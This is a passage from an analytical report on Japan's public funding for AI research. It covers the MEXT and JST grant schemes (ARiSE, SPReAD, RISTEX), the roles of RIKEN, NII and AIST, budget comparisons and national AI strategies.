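MEXT took its general direction from two cabinet plans, one for science and one for AI. It then wrote the policy and a separate set of rules for ARiSE, and JST turned those rules into an operating plan and a call for proposals. JST has less freedom with ARiSE than with a strategic objective, because MEXT specified the targets, the number of grants and their approximate size.

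### ARiSE's first grants

The state provides all of ARiSE's 32 billion yen fund, according to JST's *革新的研究開発推進基金補助金交付要綱第5条に基づく公表事項* (2026). The English call (JST, 2026) divides the projects into two types. "Strategic Target-Driven" projects work towards targets that MEXT has set in materials, biology and large research facilities. "International/Convergent" projects bring in strong research groups from friendly countries and can be in any field.

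MEXT's *AI for Science 革新的研究推進事業（ARiSE）* (2026) requires every ARiSE project to have two leaders, an AI researcher and a specialist in the scientific field. The specialist knows which questions matter and whether an answer is plausible, and the AI researcher knows what a model can reliably do. Projects run until FY2028 at the latest, and those that progress well may get more money.

JST received 203 applications for ARiSE and chose 31 with the help of 82 advisers. These results come from JST's *AI for Science革新的研究推進事業（ARiSE）新規採択課題の決定について* (2026), published on 29 September, and the planned sizes come from MEXT.

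| Target or type | Planned size of each grant | Applications | Grants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1-1: General AI model and agents for materials science | 3 billion yen | 1 | 1 |
| 1-2: Complete AI-driven system for developing materials | 3 billion yen | 3 | 1 |
| 1-3: AI for specific materials | 1 billion yen | 22 | 4 |
| 2: AI models for biological products and drugs | 2 billion yen | 35 | 4 |
| 3: AI for large research facilities | 2 billion yen | 9 | 2 |
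| International/Convergent | 200 million yen | 133 | 19 |

Under the strategic targets, 12 of 70 applications succeeded (17 per cent), compared with 19 of 133 (14 per cent) in the international type. However, only four applications competed for the two grants of 3 billion yen, while 133 competed for the 19 international grants, which were worth about 3.8 billion yen in total.

The single application for target 1-1 does not prove that the winner is weak. MEXT limited the strategic targets to work that teams had already prepared or started, and few groups in Japan could have been ready to build a general AI model for materials science. With only one grant on offer and seven weeks to apply, the leading groups may also have applied together, which could be better for a national model than splitting the data and computers between rivals.

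Even so, with no other proposal for comparison, the advisers could judge whether this one was good enough, but not whether another team would have done the work better or for less money. Any real competition took place earlier, when MEXT wrote the target and researchers decided whom to work with. That stage is much harder for outsiders to see. The target also calls for the winning team to develop international benchmarks for its own model. Outside researchers should have a say in those benchmarks, since there is no rival proposal to show what was possible.

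The overall materials target is also weakly worded. MEXT wants a system with the "potential" to develop new materials ten times faster than before, which a team could claim without having developed any material that fast. The two 3-billion-yen projects have a more practical test, since each must find money to continue after ARiSE ends, and the complete system must attract private investment.

### SPReAD, and the link to the Genesis Mission

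SPReAD is a separate MEXT scheme of small grants for researchers in any field who want to try using AI. ARiSE concentrates money on a few strong teams, whereas SPReAD offers about 5 million yen each to 1,000 projects, according to JST's *Building an AI research pipeline* (2026), a translated news article. SPReAD received 5 billion yen from the FY2025 supplementary budget. In an Elsevier survey cited in the same article, only 20 per cent of Japanese researchers felt they had enough training in AI, compared with 27 per cent worldwide. Small grants let researchers who lack this training find out at low cost whether AI helps their work, and demand for the grants has been very high.

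For FY2027, MEXT has requested 142 billion yen for ARiSE, more than four times the first fund, and 23.3 billion yen for SPReAD. The ARiSE money would fund several dozen projects at 500 million to 3 billion yen each, normally over three years. SPReAD would expand to about 3,000 grants of up to 6.5 million yen. A new scheme, SPReAD+, would offer about 160 mid-sized grants of up to 26 million yen over two years and support about 15 institutions.

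MEXT justifies the ARiSE request partly by a partnership with the United States. In June 2026 Japan became the first country to join the Genesis Mission, an American programme that uses supercomputers, AI and government data to speed up research. Each government will contribute 500 million dollars over five years, according to The Nation's *Japan joins US Genesis Mission with US$1bn AI science funding drive* (2026). The joint projects will include laboratories where AI and robots carry out complex experiments automatically.

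The American partnership alone does not explain the size of the request. ARiSE is only one route for the Japanese contribution, since the US energy department mentioned RIKEN and the University of Tokyo as partners, and RIKEN has its own request for work with the Genesis Mission. MEXT also wants ARiSE to fund groups of universities and companies that would build AI models from industrial data, and says it will design incentives for companies to share that data.

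If the full request were approved, JST would have to find many more teams able to use grants of this size. The first round suggests this would be easy in biology and in the international type, where JST turned down 145 applications, but much harder for large materials projects.

### RISTEX and the social effects of AI

RISTEX is the part of JST that handles research on social problems. It surveys these problems, opens research areas for a limited time, and funds universities, research institutes and non-profits. In 2016 it started Human-Information Technology Ecosystem (HITE), a programme on how society and information technologies such as AI could adapt to each other. MEXT's FY2027 budget request contains no money for HITE, but RISTEX still runs RInCA, which began in FY2020 and covers the ethical, legal and social issues (ELSI) of new technology.

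One RInCA team, led by a researcher named Nakano, assessed how willing the public is to accept automated driving and studied how the law should settle disputes and compensate victims after an accident. The industry and transport ministries used the assessment in their own projects, and the Science Council of Japan drew on the team's recommendations. The work has continued in a more practical form under a Cabinet Office programme.

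A second team, under Kojima, made a checklist of issues to settle before flying cars come into use and discussed it with companies and prefectural officials. The project is only loosely about AI, but its method would transfer easily to AI. The best argument for this kind of research is that both teams produced something officials could use before the technology became common.

RISTEX has a budget of 1.4 billion yen in FY2026, and MEXT has requested 2.0 billion for FY2027. The 142 billion yen requested for ARiSE is 71 times RISTEX's request, or more than 20 times if spread over three years. A single international ARiSE grant, at 200 million yen, is larger than RInCA's FY2026 budget of 120 million. Interviews and legal analysis cost far less than computing and laboratory robots, so RISTEX does not need a budget close to ARiSE's. But RISTEX also has to fund subjects such as care and sustainable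 development, which leaves little for AI.

MEXT proposes to change this with a new area that combines advanced technology, including AI, robotics and biotechnology, with ELSI. Natural scientists would work in the same teams as researchers from the humanities and social sciences. Companies, local governments and citizens' groups would also take part. About 15 exploratory projects would get 20 million yen a year for two and a half years, and the best could receive a larger grant. About 20 larger projects would get up to 80 million yen a year for five and a half years.

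Joint teams could deal with a problem while the technology is still easy to change. But social scientists whose funding depends on a development project may be slower to conclude that it should not go ahead. RISTEX could reduce that risk by keeping some grants for independent critics, but MEXT plans to merge the existing programmes into the new area as they end.

The new area would also soon need more than the 750 million yen requested for FY2027, which covers only half a year. With all 35 projects running at their maximum size, it would cost about 1.9 billion yen a year, nearly as much as MEXT has requested for the whole of RISTEX.

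## National AI strategies and the division of roles with RIKEN, NII and AIST

Japan's national AI strategies seldom contain direct instructions for JST. The cabinet sets priorities, and MEXT turns them into strategic objectives, budget requests and rules for JST's funds. Some strategies led to new JST programmes, but others mostly gave MEXT a new reason to fund work already under way. The strategies more directly affected the institutes that do AI research themselves. MEXT funds two of these, RIKEN and the National Institute of Informatics (NII), while AIST belongs to the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI).

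### The AIP project of 2016

In the blog post *High expectations for RIKEN's AI*, Nakamura (2019) describes the AIP project as a collaboration between MEXT, METI and the communications ministry on AI, big data, connected devices and cybersecurity. MEXT's part was split between RIKEN, a large national institute for the natural sciences, which opened the AIP Center to do its own AI research, and JST, which formed the AIP Network Laboratory to fund research elsewhere.

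JST (2016) described joint management of its AI areas "as a role of JST in the AIP project" and promised to exchange researchers and results with RIKEN. Five of the new laboratory's eight research areas came from objectives that MEXT had set in FY2013 and FY2014, on big data and on cooperation between people and machines. The other three were new and came from a FY2016 objective on AI that can use large and varied data.

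One of the new areas introduced ACT-I, a type of grant for researchers under 35. JST planned to give up to 30 of them about 3 million yen each for 16 months. About a third could then apply for up to 10 million yen a year for two more years. ACT-X, introduced three years later, was a similar grant. JST chose Masataka Goto of AIST to supervise ACT-I, so a researcher from a METI institute helped award MEXT's money from the start.

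### AI Strategy 2019 and what followed

In the Cabinet Office's *ＡＩ戦略 2019* (2019), the government admitted that Japan was behind in AI and that its basic research, general-purpose research and work for particular industries had developed separately, with little activity across them. To address this, the strategy named a group of "core centres", each of which would try to lead the world in its own field. It assigned theory to RIKEN's AIP Center, practical use to AIST's AI centre, and language technology and models of the brain to two centres at NICT, the communications ministry's research institute. The core centres did not include JST or NII.

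The government also set up a steering committee for the core centres, which was to meet every two months, according to the Cabinet Office. A wider network, with AIST as its secretariat, would connect the centres with universities. It was to start with a website, symposia and joint exhibitions, and the Cabinet Office left sharing data and computing power for later. This coordination was light, given that the problem it addressed came largely from separate ministries and budgets.

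For JST, the most important part of the strategy was probably "Trusted Quality AI", one of four fields of core research in the Cabinet Office's outline for the committee, alongside basic theory, computing devices and system components. MEXT then set its "Trusted AI" objective for FY2020. The similar wording and the timing suggest that the strategy led to new JST research areas in this case, although JST funded them through its existing types of grant.

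The government updated the AI strategy in 2021 and 2022. Its science and technology basic plan of March 2021 was more specific about JST. The plan named the Strategic Basic Research Programs and called for a focus on young researchers from FY2021, continuous support for excellent ones, and more work with the humanities and social sciences, according to an extract in MEXT's *令和8年度科学技術予算について* (2026). JST already had ACT-X for young researchers. A PRESTO area led by Satoshi Kurihara of Keio University combines the sciences and humanities, in line with the plan.

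The FY2023 supplementary budget gave JST 21.3 billion yen for a new fund to train AI researchers. MEXT had designated next-generation AI as an urgent national field. The fund lets young researchers work independently at whichever institution suits them best, and gives doctoral students research money and enough to live on.

### The AI Act and the basic plans

The Diet passed the AI Act in May 2025. Article 9 requires the state to strengthen cooperation between government, research institutions and businesses that use AI. Article 14 requires it to train specialists for every stage from basic research to everyday use. MEXT cites both articles in support of the AIP project, but the project was already nine years old when the law passed, so the Act mostly gave JST's AI areas a new justification.

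The Act also requires a national AI plan. The cabinet adopted the first one on 23 December 2025. Four days earlier, Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi had told the responsible minister to expand it by summer 2026 with investment targets, a data strategy and plans for training people, according to the Cabinet Office.

Japan's seventh science and technology basic plan came out in March 2026. Its core is the revival of Japanese science, according to JST's *FY2026 Budget Approved* (2026), a translated news article. The plan commits to "AI for Science", and MEXT published its own policy on the subject the same month. MEXT had included ARiSE's first fund in a draft supplementary budget by 9 December 2025, before the cabinet adopted either plan, so officials were presumably preparing the plans and the budget at the same time.

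The revised AI plan appeared on 14 July 2026. Jiji Press' *Japan Revises AI Policy Guidelines to Bolster Cybersecurity* (2026) linked the quick revision to advances such as Claude Mythos, a model from the American company Anthropic, and to the growing threat of cyberattacks. The Cabinet Office's *Japan's Second Artificial Intelligence Basic Plan* (2026) identifies two kinds of AI the government chose because it thinks Japan can succeed in them. "Vertical AI" is built for one industry or type of work, using knowledge gathered in the workplace, and "physical AI" acts through machines. The government wants to avoid relying too much on any one country or company for either.

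For JST, the revision has so far mainly changed how its work is described. MEXT describes the industrial part of its FY2027 request for ARiSE as a step towards vertical AI. JST opened two areas on physical AI in 2025, more than a year before the revision. The emphasis on cybersecurity matters more to NICT, which uses AI to defend networks and works on protecting AI systems.

NII gained the most specific support. The plan commits to trustworthy AI models, including ones that anyone can download and use, and MEXT quotes that commitment in the request for NII's language-model project.

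### What the research institutes do

RIKEN's AIP Center had 683 people in 46 teams and units in December 2025. It reorganised in April 2026, following a review by a MEXT committee two years earlier, and now has three parts, according to MEXT:

- Mathematical Intelligence studies the theory of machine learning, including how to learn from unreliable data and how to tell causes from mere correlations.
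- Physical Intelligence develops theory for general-purpose AI in surroundings that keep changing.
- Domain Intelligence applies AI to medicine, disaster prevention and the sciences.

Taiji Suzuki and a colleague recently studied why language models do better when they write out their reasoning. They showed that a model learns to solve logic problems much more efficiently if it is trained to produce the intermediate steps. The centre is best known for this kind of theoretical work.

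NII builds language models and publishes them in full, along with the training data. Its research group, LLM-jp, began in 2023, and the institute opened a dedicated centre in 2024. By April 2026 it had released models that beat GPT-4o and Qwen3-8B on some tests, according to MEXT. GPT-4o dates from 2024 and Qwen3-8B is a small model, so NII is not close to the best commercial systems. But its openness is scientifically valuable because researchers can search the training data for the source of a model's factual error, which is impossible with most commercial models. About 2,700 people from universities and companies had joined the group's study meetings by May 2026.

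AIST's AI centre, AIRC, opened in 2015 and works more closely with business. It has done joint research with more than 40 companies. In an early project, it collected data from sensors on 41 wind turbines and trained software to recognise signs of failure. According to AIRC, in one case from 2015 the software detected a problem in early July, when staff had noticed nothing, and staff did not discuss what to do until mid-September. The project's money came from NEDO, which funds research for METI much as JST does for MEXT.

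### Comparing the budgets

All figures are in billions of yen and come from MEXT. The FY2027 column gives requests that the cabinet has not yet approved.

| Institution and work | FY2025 supplementary | FY2026 initial | FY2027 request |
|---|---|---|---|
| JST: AIP Network Laboratory | – | 9.4 | No separate figure |
| JST: CRONOS (information and communication) | – | 2.0 | 3.5 |
| JST: ARiSE | 32.0 | – | 142.0 |
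| RIKEN: AIP Center | – | 2.7 or 2.8 | 2.8 |
| RIKEN: AI models for science (TRIP-AGIS) | 2.8 | 2.5 or 2.6 | 20.3 |
| NII: open language models | 4.7 | 0.8 | 8.3 |

The table has no row for AIST because its money comes through METI, and MEXT's budget does not cover it.

MEXT put the AIP Center's FY2026 budget at 2.7 billion yen in April and June 2026, then at 2.8 billion in the FY2027 request. Both figures are estimates within RIKEN's operating grant. The difference is probably due to rounding, since MEXT gives 12.2 billion yen for the whole AIP project in FY2026, and subtracting JST's 9.44 billion leaves about 2.76 billion. The two figures for TRIP-AGIS differ by the same amount.

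MEXT has changed what it counts in its "AI for Science" total. In April 2026, it put the FY2026 total at 19.3 billion yen. Its FY2027 request gives 56.3 billion yen for the same year, largely because the total now includes supercomputers and more of the country's research databases. The request itself is for 378.9 billion yen, nearly seven times the FY2026 total under the new definition. Comparing it with the older figure would make the increase look almost twentyfold.

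The government's plan for a Japanese AI model is far larger than all of this. Japan will invest about 6 billion US dollars (about 1 trillion yen) in a model developed by a consortium called Noetra, according to CNA's *Japan plans sovereign AI model, 10 million AI robots* (2026). That is more than a hundred times what MEXT has requested for NII's models in FY2027. The comparison is rough, since the first sum is for a whole project and the second for one year, but the gap is large enough that competing on size can hardly be NII's job. It makes more sense for NII to study models openly and train people, some of whom will probably go on to work on commercial models.

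### Where the roles overlap

Funding and research are clearly separate in the accounts but much less so in personnel. In April 2026, five of the AIP Network Laboratory's 17 supervisors also had posts at RIKEN. The areas they supervised contained 92 of the laboratory's 339 projects. One of the five, Naonori Ueda, is deputy director of the AIP Center. Another, Ichiro Takeuchi, leads a RIKEN team and has also held a CREST grant.

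NII has similar connections. Akiko Aizawa, who supervises the CREST area on trustworthy AI, works there, as do at least two of the area's 12 team leaders. AIST's link is at a higher level, since Jun-ichi Tsujii, the first director of its AI centre, has been one of JST's program directors.

These connections help JST find people who know the subject and can pass ideas between institutions. But a researcher whose approach is out of favour at RIKEN may face some of the same people when applying to JST, which weakens one of the main advantages of having a separate funder.

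JST's and RIKEN's halves of the AIP project have separate operating grants and choose their own research, although MEXT describes them as running together. The share going to RIKEN's AIP Center has fallen. Nakamura wrote that the centre received about 30 million of the project's 70 million dollars, or about 43 per cent, but in FY2026 its share was about 23 per cent. Its budget is flat, while the budget for JST's AI areas grew by a billion yen in one year. RIKEN has nevertheless given the centre a new mission in physical AI.

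### "Science for AI" and "Science of AI"

In June 2026, a MEXT committee discussed whether Japan should do more research on AI itself, in addition to using it in other sciences. In its draft paper, MEXT distinguished "Science for AI", which draws on fields such as mathematics, physics and brain science to improve AI, from "Science of AI", which studies how AI works and fails. It acknowledged that the boundary between them is unclear and that neither term has an internationally agreed definition.

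MEXT listed 13 possible topics, in no order of priority. About half concern better AI, for example new model designs, more efficient training and lower energy use. The others include:

- how models work internally, and how people can interpret them
- why new abilities emerge as models grow
- how to measure what a model can do
- how to predict and control its behaviour
- safety, reliability and alignment.

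This is closer to the concerns of the AI safety field than most of what JST has funded so far. MEXT pointed to the US government's 2025 AI plan, which also includes interpretability and control, and argued that Japan should act because researchers who use AI need to be able to trust it and because a country that cannot understand or build AI will depend on others.

MEXT also wrote in the paper that priorities in AI now change within months, so nobody can predict the state of the technology several years ahead. It therefore wanted quick cycles of testing and revision for technology, but steady, long-term support for theory. A five-and-a-half-year CREST grant from JST suits theory much better than the study of particular models, because a team could spend most of its grant on systems that people no longer use.

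MEXT has since repeated the paper's main argument in its FY2027 budget request, but the request contains no separate programme for the 13 topics. MEXT has asked for 14.6 billion yen for AI foundations, up from 5.6 billion in the initial FY2026 budget. NII would get 57 per cent of the requested money, JST's CRONOS programme 24 per cent and the AIP Center 19 per cent. NII also had 4.7 billion yen from the FY2025 supplementary budget, so its increase is smaller than it looks.

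It is impossible to tell how much of this would go to interpretability or alignment. NII's project includes building models and improving their capabilities as well as studying their transparency, and MEXT wants it to produce a stronger model with coding and agent functions in FY2027. CRONOS is similarly broad. JST could do more through the Strategic Basic Research Programs if MEXT set an objective on alignment or control, which would be a much firmer commitment than a place on a list of 13.

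### Too many funders?

In 2019 the government complained that Japanese AI research was scattered, and the complaint still applies, for example to physical AI. JST funds it through three programs, CREST, PRESTO and Moonshot. The AIP Center has a new group working on it, and AIST has worked for years on AI for the real world. Each of these efforts has its own budget and reviews, and none is large by the standards of American or Chinese robotics companies.

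The usual argument for having several funders is that they spread the risk. Nobody knows which approach to AI will succeed, and a single funder might reject the right one. Japan has benefited from having several funders before, as with Akasaki's work on gallium nitride. The argument is strongest for small grants. Ten PRESTO researchers with ten different ideas cost at most 400 million yen in total, and it does little harm if two of the ideas are similar.

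The case for having several funders is much weaker for large models and complete robots, where each team needs expensive computers, data or machines, and splitting the money may leave every team with too little. The case also depends on the funders making different judgements, which may not happen in robotics because Tetsuya Ogata has roles in both CREST and Moonshot. Japan would do better to keep many separate sources of small grants while pooling computing power and data for large projects.

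There are a few signs of coordination between institutions and ministries. NII shares its models and methods with everyone, and MEXT wants the communications ministry's fund for next-generation networks to take up promising CRONOS results. The government's July 2026 plan would also strengthen the office that coordinates AI policy and create a council of industry, universities and government. But MEXT and METI still control separate budgets, and a council cannot move money between them.
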